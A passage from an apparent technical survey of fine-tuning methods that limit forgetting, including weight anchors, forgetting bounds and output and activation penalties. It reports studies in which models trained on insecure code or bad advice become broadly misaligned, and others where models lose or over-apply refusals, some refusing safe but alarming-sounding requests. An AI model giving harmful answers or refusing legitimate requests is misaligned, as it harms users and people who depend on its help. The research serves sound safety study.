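With K = K′ = 10, E = 1 and λ = 1,000, the weights move by at most 0.02 and the protected outputs change by at most 0.2. A developer who knows K and K′ can therefore make the anchor strong enough to bound behavior.

Those constants are hard to obtain. Measuring gradients at θ_ref gives the sensitivity at one point, but the argument needs a bound that holds at every point the weights might reach. The layer-by-layer calculation gives a guaranteed bound, but for a deep network it is usually far too large to use. The constants also depend on the inputs, so a small K for the fine-tuning data does not imply a small K′ for requests that the model should refuse.

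Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also bounded the difference between the fine-tuned network and its linear approximation at θ_ref. If this difference were small, a developer could use the linear argument for a deep network. But their bound keeps growing with training time, so it supports the approximation only for a limited period and is not an ultimate bound.

A developer can also start from the required behavior and work back to the weights. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) take a requirement such as a maximum error rate on an old task. They search for a large region around the current weights in which every setting of the weights provably meets the requirement. In its simplest form, the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Training can then use any data and any algorithm, as long as it projects the weights back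 into the box.

The box can be wide for weights that hardly affect the old task and narrow for those that affect it more, whereas a uniform limit on distance does not distinguish between them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image classification, hate-speech detection and adaptation to new languages. It matched or exceeded standard methods at preventing forgetting and also provided a guarantee.

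The guarantee covers only the stated requirement, and only on the kind of data used to certify it. Because those data are a finite sample, the guarantee holds with a stated probability. It may also leave little room for learning. A box that contains only the current weights is always safe but permits no update, and even a large box may extend in directions that do not help the new task.

### Forecasting which facts a model forgets

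Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tried to bound the probability that a fine-tuning run makes a language model forget a particular fact. They used models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In most experiments, they taught the model 320 associations, each pairing a made-up entity with one of four labels, and chose 64 of them to protect. They then trained it on 128 new associations. In other experiments, they protected 64 true facts that the model already knew and trained it on false statements about other subjects.

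The second stage used LoRA with rank 8 and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient on a small batch of examples at each step. Su and Zhang clipped the gradient to a maximum length of 1 and trained for 40 steps in most runs. They checked each fact's margin every 10 steps and counted the fact as forgotten if the margin was below zero at any check.

To predict the margins, they measured how each one responded to small changes in the trained parameters. They made one reference run with a fixed order of training examples, then repeated it many times, each time nudging the parameters by 0.02 along one of eight directions at a chosen step. The resulting change in a fact's margin, divided by the size of the nudge, is a response coefficient. If the response is linear, these coefficients predict the effect of any small combination of nudges.

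For new combinations of nudges at a learning rate of 0.002, the correlation between predicted and measured margin changes was between 0.974 and 0.998 in six models. The eight nudge directions came from the gradients of the margins. With random directions, the correlation was only 0.057, because the nudges changed the margins by less than the numerical noise.

Su and Zhang then used the response coefficients for five forecasts about forgetting, fixing a criterion for success before each test. All five failed on new data:

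- Forecasts of each fact's probability of being forgotten had a mean error of 0.060, above the limit of 0.05, and every error was a false alarm.
- Changing the direction of added noise was supposed to change the forgetting rate by 0.145. The measured difference was 0.032, with a 95 percent interval from −0.043 to 0.105.
- A measure of change in the response coefficients had ranked facts by prediction error with a correlation of 0.639. On new facts the correlation was 0.075.
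- Two models with the same margins were supposed to have the same range of possible futures, but a statistical test rejected this.
- A forecast of how runs would diverge got the amount roughly right but missed the direction.

Local accuracy was not enough because forgetting takes parameter changes well beyond the tested range. In the smallest model, Su and Zhang had checked the response coefficients for parameter changes up to 0.08. A typical protected fact had a margin of 0.71 and a response of 0.50 per unit, so making the model forget it would take a change of about 1.4, or 18 times the tested range. Facts with smaller margins would take smaller changes. Su and Zhang also proved that measurements inside a region cannot determine what happens outside it, because two training processes can match exactly inside the region and still have very different probabilities of forgetting.

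### The Freedman bound

Su and Zhang therefore bounded the probability that a margin would ever fall to a boundary just above zero, a more modest goal than predicting the course of forgetting. In the reference run, a fact's margin follows a known path. In a run with a different order of examples, each step adds a small random deviation, which the response coefficients convert into a change in the margin. Given all earlier steps, the next deviation is zero on average. A running sum of such deviations is a martingale, and Freedman's inequality limits the probability that it moves a given distance from its starting value.

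The bound uses four quantities, all available before the new run starts:

- a is the smallest distance between the reference margin and the boundary, which Su and Zhang set at 0.01.
- V is a limit on the total variance of the random changes in the margin.
- c is the largest change that a single step can cause.
- R limits the error that comes from changes in the response coefficients. A nudge at step 10 may affect the margin differently at step 20 than at step 40, and R is the most that such differences can add up to.

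The random changes have to cover the distance a, but changing coefficients could cover up to R of it. That leaves a − R, and if this is positive, the probability of reaching the boundary is at most

exp{−(a − R)² / (2[V + c(a − R)/3])}

Suppose a = 0.5, V = 0.01 and c = 0.01. The bound then depends strongly on R:

| R | a − R | Bound on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00002 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.0009 |
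| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 or more | 0 or less | None |

Su and Zhang certified a fact when its bound was below 0.05, which in this example requires R to be below about 0.245. They also tested a simplified bound and an Azuma bound, both of which set R to zero. The Azuma bound also replaces V with the largest variance that clipping allows.

### Results on new runs

The study covered 112 conditions, each a combination of model, data, learning rate and random seed. In nearly all of them, Su and Zhang made 32 new runs from the same starting point. They counted a bound as violated if the model forgot at least one certified fact significantly more often than the bound allowed. The percentages in the table exclude facts that the reference run forgot. The last column counts each certified fact once per new run.

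| Bound | Facts certified | Conditions with a violation | Certified facts forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 81.0% | 14 | 344 of 118,928 |
| Complete | 23.8% | 0 | 0 of 34,256 |
| Azuma | 17.3% | 0 | 0 of 24,688 |

The simplified bound would have passed a test based on totals, since its values allowed about 468 cases of forgetting and only 344 occurred. It failed because the cases were concentrated in a few facts. All 34 facts that violated it had R ≥ a, so the complete bound would not have certified any of them.

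On those 34 facts, the response coefficients were wrong for the new runs. The median ratio of actual to predicted variation in the final margins was 14.6, compared with 1.6 for facts with R below a. A large R means that the response changes a lot even along the reference run, so coefficients measured there are less likely to describe a different run.

Most facts with a large R survived every run, so the complete bound is conservative. The statistical test is also weak within a single condition, because a fact with a bound of 0.05 counted as a violation only if the model forgot it in at least 8 of the 32 runs. The pooled count of zero out of 34,256 is stronger evidence, since the bound would have allowed about 131.

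Su and Zhang noticed the role of R only after seeing some of the results, so they tested it on 43 further conditions with criteria fixed in advance. The complete bound held in all 43, but the simplified bound failed on three facts, each with R ≥ a. This fits the earlier pattern, but three facts are too few to confirm it.

The same runs show how little we can infer about forgetting from a limit on distance. Clipping keeps each step no longer than the learning rate, so 40 steps at a learning rate of 0.012 can move the trained parameters by at most 0.48. In the smallest model, with invented facts and this learning rate, three seeds had this same limit but gave 0, 50 and 242 cases of forgetting.

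Su and Zhang also rebuilt one condition with the same settings, software and type of processor, and got a different starting model and a different amount of forgetting. A bound calculated for one starting point therefore cannot be reused for another. The measurements also take about as much computation as 38 full runs at the median. A developer could instead make 59 runs and, if a fact survived them all, conclude with 95 percent confidence that its probability of being forgotten is below 0.05. Su and Zhang point out that either approach makes sense only when a developer will repeat an update many times from one starting model, for example to adapt it for many users.

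### Conditions on the forgetting bound

Su and Zhang proved the bound for a linear approximation of the margin. Applying it to the real model requires assuming that the real margin stays within a known distance of the approximation throughout the run. They did not verify this assumption, so the evidence that the complete bound works on real models is experimental. The variance estimate was also too low for most facts, and the certified facts survived because they were far enough from the boundary that the error did not matter.

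The runs were short, with 40 steps in most conditions and 80 in eight, and all used clipped SGD. Under Adam, the usual choice for language models, the response to a nudge stopped being proportional to the nudge's size after about ten steps, so the method would need a different model of the response. Su and Zhang did not test full fine-tuning.

The bound also covers only facts that the developer has listed in advance, each with four possible answers. A refusal or an open-ended answer has no single strongest alternative, so the developer would have to define a margin for it before applying the bound.

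None of the runs used a weight anchor. If an anchor kept the response coefficients from changing, it would lower R, and the complete bound could certify more facts. A developer could test this by repeating the measurements with an anchor, but runs this short would barely test one of ordinary strength. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.012, the anchor would remove less than 5 percent of the displacement over 40 steps.

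## What happens to behavior when weights are anchored

Luo and colleagues tested how an anchor affects a model's behavior as well as its weights. They fine-tuned the model for long enough that even a weak anchor would have an effect, and measured both the sentences it produced and its internal representations.

### A grammar with half its rules deleted

The model learned an artificial language in which every sentence has 16 tokens. To write a sentence, a program picks one of 24 symbols and replaces it with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with a pair, and so on for four levels. Every symbol has six possible pairs, which are synonyms for that symbol, and the program chooses among them at random. No pair belongs to two symbols, so each sentence has only one possible derivation.

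Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this language for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol at every level and fine-tuned the model on sentences that used only the other three. The fine-tuning data contained no new rules and did not explicitly penalize the deleted ones.

To measure generation, they had the model write 8,192 sentences at each checkpoint, worked out each one's derivation, and counted how often it used a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, this happened about half the time.

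To measure representation, they took a sentence written with the remaining rules and replaced one pair with a deleted synonym. The pretrained model computes almost the same activations (the numbers passed between its layers) for both versions, because the underlying symbol is the same. If the activations become less similar during fine-tuning, the model no longer represents the two pairs as synonyms. As a check, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to identify a symbol from the activations. They trained it only on remaining rules and tested it only on deleted ones, so it could succeed only if the model still represented both in the same way.

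### Fast suppression and slow decay

Use of the deleted rules fell to nearly zero early in fine-tuning. The lowest level, which produces the tokens, changed first, and higher levels took longer. By the scaling that Luo and colleagues found, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one.

The representations stayed almost intact for orders of magnitude more steps before they began to decay. In between, the model almost never used a deleted rule in its own output but could still interpret one. Given the start of a sentence written with deleted rules, it predicted the next token nearly as well as the best possible predictor.

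Luo and colleagues repeated the run at three learning rates to find out what drives each change. The time to suppression of the behavior was proportional to 1/η, as expected from a steady push, whereas the time to decay of the representations was proportional to 1/η², as expected from a random walk. Cutting the learning rate tenfold therefore makes the behavior take 10 times as long to disappear and the representations 100 times as long.

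In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues removed the steady pressure against the deleted rules by changing the loss to ignore any wrong token whose score was already more than 8 nats below the top score. The deleted-rule rate then leveled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. Continued suppression of the deleted rules therefore did not cause the decay, and accumulated noise is the likely cause.

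The decay eventually affects outputs. Early in fine-tuning, when Luo and colleagues gave the model the first half of a sentence containing deleted rules, it usually completed the sentence correctly using the remaining rules. Much later in fine-tuning, many more of its completions broke the grammar. This almost never happened when the first half contained no deleted rules. The fine-tuning data contained none either, so a test on similar data would have missed the damage. Parameter drift in an adaptive controller stays hidden in the same way until the input changes.

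### The effect of the anchor

Luo and colleagues then added a separate pull toward the pretrained weights and compared it with ordinary weight decay toward zero. The runs with this pull were much longer than the added pull's time constant.

| | No pull | Pull toward pretrained weights | Pull toward zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from pretrained weights | Keeps growing | Levels off, sooner if λ is larger | Grows faster once decay takes effect |
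| Use of deleted rules | Falls quickly | Falls just as quickly | Falls just as quickly |
| Representation of deleted rules | Decays late | Decays later, or not at all if λ is large enough | Decays earlier if λ is large enough |

The probe's accuracy stayed close to 100 percent for the whole run when the anchor was strong enough. The weakest anchor only delayed the decline. Weight decay sped up the decline when its time constant was shorter than the time noise alone needed to erode the representations. When the time constant was longer, weight decay made little difference because noise did most of the damage first.

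The anchor may have failed to slow the suppression simply because suppression ended long before one time constant had passed. But the deleted-rule rate also stayed low afterward, when the anchor had had ample time to act, and even the strongest anchor in the experiment raised it only slightly. The weights had to move only a short distance to suppress the rules, and the training signal held them there against the anchor's pull.

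Leakage affects a controller in the same way. It stops parameters from drifting in directions that the data do not determine, but only adds a bias in directions that they do. The slightly higher use of deleted rules under a strong anchor corresponds to that bias.

The experiment supports the claim that an anchor protects representations from noise, but not the claim that it keeps a model's outputs close to the original's, because the outputs changed almost completely while the weights were still close to θ_ref. For the anchored runs, Luo and colleagues reported only the distance, the deleted-rule rate and the probe's accuracy. It is reasonable to infer from the probe that an anchored model would still correctly complete sentences with deleted rules, but they did not report testing this.

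### Why a small distance is enough

A training signal can overcome an anchor easily when many weights contribute to the same output. Suppose a model chooses between a remaining rule and a deleted one, each with probability one half, and the new data always show the remaining one. Let n weights each add their displacement to the log-odds of the remaining rule, and let p be the probability of the deleted rule. The data push every weight with force p, and an L2-SP penalty pulls it back with force λ times its displacement. Training stops when the two are equal, so each weight has moved by p/λ and the log-odds have changed by np/λ. Solving for p gives these results:

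| Weights that share the change | λ | Final probability of the deleted rule | Total distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 16% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.009% | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.4% | 0.03 |

The same penalty that preserves a good part of the old behavior with one weight preserves almost none of it with 10,000 weights, although the total distance the weights move is less than a tenth as large. Making the penalty a thousand times stronger still leaves the deleted rule at 3.4 percent. A penalty strong enough to keep p near one half would also stop the model from learning anything else that depends on those weights.

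In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the training signal produced the change that the new data required. A steady signal can also cause unintended damage. Han and colleagues, for example, traced forgetting to the output weights of tokens missing from the new data. By changing one line of the optimizer, they removed between 39 and 68 percent of this forgetting in seven stable configurations. Editing the same weights after training recovered less than 5 percent, so the protection has to be applied during training.

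### Natural language and code

Luo and colleagues looked for the two timescales in natural language with a model of about 34 million parameters. They pretrained it on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had nearly stopped writing French. To measure representation, they compared the activations for a French sentence with those for the same sentence with its words shuffled. The two sets of activations became more alike only after about step 100, a sign that the model was losing the ability to encode a coherent French sentence.

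When trained on both languages again, the model recovered its French almost immediately if training restarted from step 100, but from step 1,000 or later it needed nearly as much training as a model that had never been trained on French. Fine-tuning on French alone gave similar results, as did an English–Turkish pair.

They also fine-tuned two code models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use a single style of indentation or string formatting. The separation of timescales appeared in these models only in some cases.

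The anchor, the different learning rates and the modified loss were tested only on the artificial grammar, so nobody has shown that noise causes the slower decay in the language models. In all of these experiments, the fine-tuning data were a narrower version of the pretraining data. Data that teach new rules may supply a steady signal that changes the representations directly, and an anchor would then have to resist that signal as well as noise.

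### Small weight changes and broad misalignment

The spread of misalignment from insecure code to unrelated questions is an example of emergent misalignment. Work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues suggests that an anchor would favor this spread rather than confine the change to the subject of the training data.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) found that making a model broadly misaligned takes a smaller weight change than making it misaligned on one subject, and that the broad solution is more stable. This is how Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues summarize the finding in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026).

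An earlier post by the same group, *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, describes experiments of this kind. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. The researchers had to penalize changes to the model's outputs in other subjects to confine the bad advice to medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

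The researchers compared the two solutions in three setups: a single vector added to the activations, a LoRA of rank 1 and a LoRA of rank 32. In each, they scaled the trained parameters up and down and measured the loss on the medical data. The narrow solution typically needed larger parameters to reach its lowest loss, and even then its loss was higher than the broad solution's. Random noise in the parameters also damaged it more. When they removed the output penalty and continued training, the narrow model became broadly misaligned.

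It is unclear why the broad solution fits even the medical data better. One of the researchers suggests in the comments that a narrow model must first recognize a question as medical, and that occasionally failing to do so greatly increases the cross-entropy loss. A reader objects that language models are good at recognizing medical questions.

If these measurements hold in general, a norm penalty such as L2-SP would favor broad misalignment over narrow misalignment, unless it was strong enough to prevent the model from learning either. A solution with a lower loss and a smaller |δ| has a lower penalized loss at every value of λ, and the gap grows as λ increases.

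The post also reports that the broad solution had about twice the KL divergence from the original model on both medical and general questions, so its behavior changed more even though its weights had changed less. A Fisher-weighted penalty such as EWC might favor the other solution if its importance values were computed on general questions, because the penalty would then roughly track KL divergence on those questions.

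All of this is an inference about anchors, since neither the post nor Kaczér and colleagues tested a penalty on weight distance. The post also gives only the norms of the added vector or the LoRA factors, and the size of the factors is an imperfect measure of how far the full weights move.

In the post, some models trained with a weaker output penalty also seemed to have no general misalignment until the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned parameters. Those models had learned the broad solution, but too weakly for it to show in their answers. This finding is relevant to any method that keeps changes small.

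### Similarity to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted where misalignment would appear without using weight distance. They fine-tuned models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They asked each model 822 questions that people had asked chatbots, chosen because each could have a harmful answer. Another language model scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100.

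For each question, they measured how far the model's activations before fine-tuning were from the average for the training prompts. The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models' answers before fine-tuning.

The figure overstates how well the method predicts a single answer. It comes from averages over groups of up to 20 questions at the best-performing layer, though many other layers showed the same pattern. In the three advice datasets, but not in insecure code, open-ended questions also tended to be closer to the training data, which could account for some of the correlation.

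The format of the data mattered as well as its content. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the substance the same. Models trained on the code versions gave about half as many misaligned answers on average. An anchor that measured only the length of the weight change would not account for this difference in the data.

A linear model shows how their result can be compatible with the finding on weight norms. In this model, a medical question and a general question are input vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8, and training has to change the output on the medical question by 1. The smallest parameter change that does this points along the medical input, and it also changes the output on the general question by 0.8. A change that leaves the general output unaffected must be perpendicular to the general input, so it has to be larger.

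| Parameter change | Length | Change on medical question | Change on general question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Narrow | 1.67 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Smallest, halved by an anchor | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The smallest weight change that fits the training data also affects other inputs, in proportion to their similarity to that data. Confining the effect to the training data requires moving the weights farther. If the similarity were only 0.2, the confined change would be just 2 percent longer than the smallest one. In this model, an anchor reduces how much the outputs change, but the change on the general question remains 80 percent of the change on the medical one.

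Real networks do not fit this picture when the wording of a question changes slightly. Li, Dai and colleagues appended one or a few random tokens to each of eight standard questions, which hardly altered the meaning. Average harmfulness scores for versions of the same question differed by 51 to 74 points, depending on the model, and distance from the training data predicted almost none of this variation. A direction fitted to earlier scores predicted it better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. A developer can use similarity to the training data to decide which subjects to test first, but an acceptable answer to one wording does not show that the model will answer a slightly different wording acceptably.

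### Weight distance and forgetting under two optimizers

If staying close to the pretrained weights protects old abilities, training methods that move the weights less should cause less forgetting. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) provide a test in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* Muon is an optimizer that reshapes each update to a weight matrix so that it has nearly equal strength in every direction. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an Adam-pretrained model, on mathematics problems with each optimizer. They then measured its accuracy on five commonsense reasoning tests, where the original model had averaged 63.5 percent.

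Muon-PE in the table is a variant of Muon that does the reshaping more precisely. Distances are relative to Adam's, separately for full fine-tuning and for LoRA, so they cannot be compared between the two.

| Method | Distance from pretrained weights | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, Adam | 1.00 | 6.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, Muon | 2.37 | 8.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, Muon-PE | 2.71 | 9.4 |
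| LoRA, Adam | 1.00 | 5.8 |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.83 | 6.6 |
| LoRA, Muon-PE | 0.91 | 7.1 |

In full fine-tuning, forgetting increased with the distance the weights moved, but far less than proportionally. Muon moved the weights 2.37 times as far as Adam but lost only about 1.2 times as much accuracy. Under LoRA, Adam moved the weights farthest but had the least forgetting.

The comparison between Adam and standard Muon is fairer with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, because both LoRA models reached 59.6 percent accuracy on mathematics. In full fine-tuning, Muon forgot more than Adam but also scored about four points lower on mathematics. The two LoRA models differed in forgetting by only 0.8 points, averaged over three runs, which is weak evidence that less distance causes more forgetting. The result still counts against using distance to rank models trained by different methods.

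Qu and colleagues found that Muon spread the changes in LoRA's matrices across more directions than Adam did, which may explain the reversal. Even a smaller change could disturb more of what the model had learned if it was spread across more directions, but they did not test this explanation directly.

In other comparisons, the model whose weights moved less also forgot less. *RAFT* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method that refines the training data and uses distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the method reduced the average relative weight change from 0.0524 to 0.0458 and preserved general abilities better than standard fine-tuning. Because it also changed the training data, the smaller weight change may be a side effect of the refined data rather than the reason for the improvement.

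Measuring the change in outputs instead of weights does not reliably predict forgetting either. Shenfeld and colleagues found a close link between KL divergence and forgetting in a small network, with the same curve for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 across several language models, methods and datasets, which accounts for about 27 percent of the variation, and a larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting. Its divergence estimates were based on 100 examples.

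## Comparing weight anchors with penalties on outputs and activations

A developer who wants to preserve behavior can also penalize changes in it directly. During training, the original and current models run on the same inputs, and the loss includes a penalty for any difference between their outputs or between their activations. The weights can then move any distance, as long as the outputs or activations on those inputs stay close to the original model's.

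### Four penalties on outputs and activations

A KL penalty measures the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities. Training minimizes

L(θ) + λ × (average KL divergence from the original model)

Kaczér and colleagues calculated the average over the fine-tuning data, but a developer can use any inputs. Each batch needs one extra pass through the original model. With LoRA, this pass does not require a second copy of the model, because switching off the trained addition restores the original.

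For small weight changes, the KL divergence is about ½δᵀFδ, so the penalty acts like EWC but includes interactions between weights. The KL penalty also stays accurate for large changes. In the earlier one-weight model, reversing an answer with probability 0.999 gives an EWC penalty of less than 0.1 at λ = 1, while the KL divergence is 6.9 nats.

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, proposed an output penalty for image classifiers whose original training data are no longer available. Before training on a new task, they ran the original network on the new images and recorded its probabilities y for the old classes. During training, they penalized the cross-entropy between these and the current probabilities ŷ:

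−Σ y′ᵢ log ŷ′ᵢ

The primes mean that Li and Hoiem first raised each probability to the power 1/T and rescaled the results to sum to 1. They used T = 2, which turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.91 and 0.09, so unlikely answers count for more. This cross-entropy differs from a KL divergence only by a constant, and *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) writes the penalty in the KL form. Li and Hoiem found that other reasonable measures of similarity worked almost as well.

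LDIFS (ℓ2 distance in feature space) compares activations instead of outputs. Its penalty is λ|x_θ − x_ref|², where x_θ and x_ref are vectors of activations from the current and original models. Kaczér and colleagues built these vectors from every fifth layer, at every token position.

Dark experience replay (DER) requires the developer to store old inputs, each with the original model's logits z, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The penalty is λ times the average of |f_θ(x) − z|², where f_θ(x) is the current model's logits. The stored logits can take up a lot of space. For a model with 32,000 possible tokens, 250 examples of 200 tokens each produce 1.6 billion logits, which take up 3.2 gigabytes at two bytes each.

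### Strength without counting weights

With L2-SP, the λ needed to preserve a behavior depends on how many weights share the change. The earlier example involved a choice between two equally likely rules, with λ = 0.1. The rule missing from the new data kept a probability of 16 percent if one weight controlled the choice, but almost zero if 10,000 weights did.

An output penalty does not have this problem. Suppose the penalty is a cross-entropy without softening (T = 1), on the same inputs as the new data. The two cross-entropies then add up to 1 + λ times a single cross-entropy, whose target is

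(p_data + λp_ref)/(1 + λ)

Here p_data is the distribution of answers in the new data and p_ref is the original model's distribution. Cross-entropy is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the target, so a sufficiently flexible model ends at this weighted average. In the example, the missing rule keeps a probability of 0.05/1.1, or 4.5 percent, however many weights are involved.

An output penalty can also support a guarantee about how much the model's outputs change. The KL divergence is zero at the start of training, so if the penalized loss never rises above its starting value, the average divergence is at most the fall in L(θ) divided by λ. By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability can differ between two distributions by more than √(KL/2). If the loss fell by 0.5 nats and λ was 10, the average divergence is at most 0.05 nats, and next-token probabilities changed by at most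 0.16 on average. At λ = 0.1 the bound is 1.6, which is uninformative because a probability cannot change by more than 1. The developer can still measure the divergence after training and apply Pinsker's inequality to it.

This guarantee covers only the inputs included in the average. A bound on weight distance applies to the whole model, but for a deep network it is usually too loose to limit the outputs.

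### Keeping refusals through ordinary fine-tuning

Alssum and colleagues compared EWC with these alternatives on LLaMA2-7B. They first trained the model on 10,000 examples to refuse harmful requests and answer safe ones. They then fine-tuned it on a harmless task, such as school mathematics or writing Python code. Finally, they tested it on three collections of harmful requests and used another model to judge whether each response was unsafe.

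Their version of Learning without Forgetting is closer to LDIFS than to the original. On the new task's data, it penalizes the squared distance between the two models' last hidden states, which the output layer turns into probabilities. DER replayed 250 stored harmful requests when the new task was mathematics and 500 when it was code. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Method | Harmful requests answered after math | Math problems solved | Harmful requests answered after code | Code problems solved |
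|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |

EWC was too weak for the mathematics task and too strong for the code task, where it prevented most of the harm but also more than half of the learning. A different λ might have given a better balance on either task, so these results do not establish EWC's best possible performance. They do show that it is hard to choose in advance how strongly to pull on the weights.

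Learning without Forgetting preserved refusals without using any harmful requests. Holding the hidden states steady on mathematics questions was evidently enough to keep the model refusing harmful requests unrelated to mathematics. This transfer is useful, but the penalty does not guarantee it.

Learning without Forgetting failed when the fine-tuning data contained many harmful examples. With a fifth of the mathematics data replaced by harmful requests and compliant answers, the model answered 55.6 percent of harmful test requests, compared with 83.3 percent after plain fine-tuning and 3.5 percent with DER. With a tenth replaced, Alssum and colleagues report 2.7 percent for Learning without Forgetting. That figure may be unreliable, because the rates they report for all three of their tasks at that level are identical to those for clean data.

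DER's success came with more refusals of safe requests that merely sounded dangerous. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the model trained with DER refused 14.4 percent of these requests after mathematics training, compared with 3.0 percent for Learning without Forgetting. DER's store held only harmful requests with refusals, so it contained no examples of the original model answering a safe question that sounded alarming.

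### Preventing emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to induce emergent misalignment, in which harmful behavior spreads to unrelated subjects. They used four datasets, on code, law, medicine and security, each with about 6,000 subtly harmful answers. They then asked the model general questions and counted the coherent answers that a judge model scored as badly misaligned.

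They tested a KL penalty with λ = 0.1 and LDIFS with λ = 1. They also tried mixing 5 percent harmless examples into the training data, selected because misaligned models predict them much worse than the aligned model does. To measure how much each method hindered harmless learning, they trained the model on arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped and on questions in Faroese. The table gives percentages. The first two columns are averaged over the four harmful datasets, and the third is averaged over three versions of the arithmetic.

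| Method | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, trained subject | Swapped arithmetic correct | Faroese correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 |

The KL penalty removed about 92 percent of the general misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning swapped arithmetic at all. The weighted-average formula would not predict complete failure, since it gives the new data 91 percent of the weight at λ = 0.1. But the formula describes where training ends, not how long it takes, and Kaczér and colleagues generally trained for only one pass through the data. The model learned Faroese without difficulty, so the penalty does not block every unfamiliar task.

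Another experiment used the KL penalty in reinforcement learning on school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 66.3 to 90.7 percent without the penalty and to 87.7 percent with a penalty strength of 0.1. At a strength of 1, accuracy fell below its starting value, to 61.3 percent.

The choice of inputs for the penalty helps explain these drawbacks. Kaczér and colleagues calculated the divergence on the fine-tuning data, where the model was supposed to change. The earlier post on narrow misalignment instead describes penalizing changes on other subjects, and the model still learned its new task of giving bad medical advice. A penalty on the training inputs opposes all learning, harmful or useful. Using separate inputs lets the model learn the new task, but protects only the behavior those inputs represent.

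The trade-off also varied with the data. On code, a KL penalty of strength 0.03 cut general misalignment from 4.0 to 0.5 percent and barely reduced the insecure code the model had been trained to write. On legal advice, the same strength reduced general misalignment only from 25.3 to 18.4 percent. Raising it to 0.1 cut the rate to 3.0 percent but also reduced bad legal advice from 22.7 to 9.2 percent.

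LDIFS had almost no effect at any strength from 0.01 to 1, probably because the penalty was too weak throughout this range. If it had been holding the activations in place, a hundredfold increase in strength should have changed what the model learned. Alssum and colleagues' success with hidden states also suggests that penalties on activations can work when they are strong enough.

### Activation changes come from weight changes

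Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that constraining weights alone cannot preserve safety. They consider a layer that multiplies its input activations h by a matrix W and then applies a nonlinear function. To first order, fine-tuning changes the product Wh by

WΔh + ΔWh

A constraint on weights keeps the weight change, ΔW, small. But they argue that the change in activations, Δh, could still be large, and that W would pass it on or amplify it, producing a harmful output.

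For a given prompt, however, Δh cannot change independently of the weights. If no weights change during fine-tuning, Δh is zero in every layer. The first layer receives the same text as before and produces the same output, so each later layer also receives the same input and produces the same output.

The equation does show how later layers can amplify a small change in one layer. Take three layers with one weight each, all equal to 10. An input of 1 gives an output of 1,000. Raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the output to 1,001. At the third layer, ΔW is zero, and the whole change comes from Δh, the rise in the layer's input from 100 to 100.1. A constraint on the third weight alone would miss this, but an anchor on all three would pull the first weight back toward 10. The argument therefore shows a weakness in constraints that cover only some weights, and a risk from small weight changes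 that later layers amplify. It does not show that behavior can change while every weight stays at its anchor.

Peng and colleagues' own weight constraint applies only to the last matrix in each feed-forward block of the model's intermediate layers. They run the original model on harmful prompts that it refuses, find the directions in which each matrix's inputs hardly vary, and allow updates only in those directions. This leaves the matrix's outputs on those prompts almost unchanged but doesn't limit how far the weights can move from their original values.

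Their activation constraint uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations with a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They selected 100 features linked to refusals and penalized changes in those features on harmful prompts.

They then fine-tuned four models on harmless data for sentiment, news classification and mathematics. The table gives the percentage of responses to unseen malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe. Two of the averages printed in the paper do not match its scores for the three tasks, so the averages in the table are calculated from those scores.

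| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Weight constraint | Activation constraint | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
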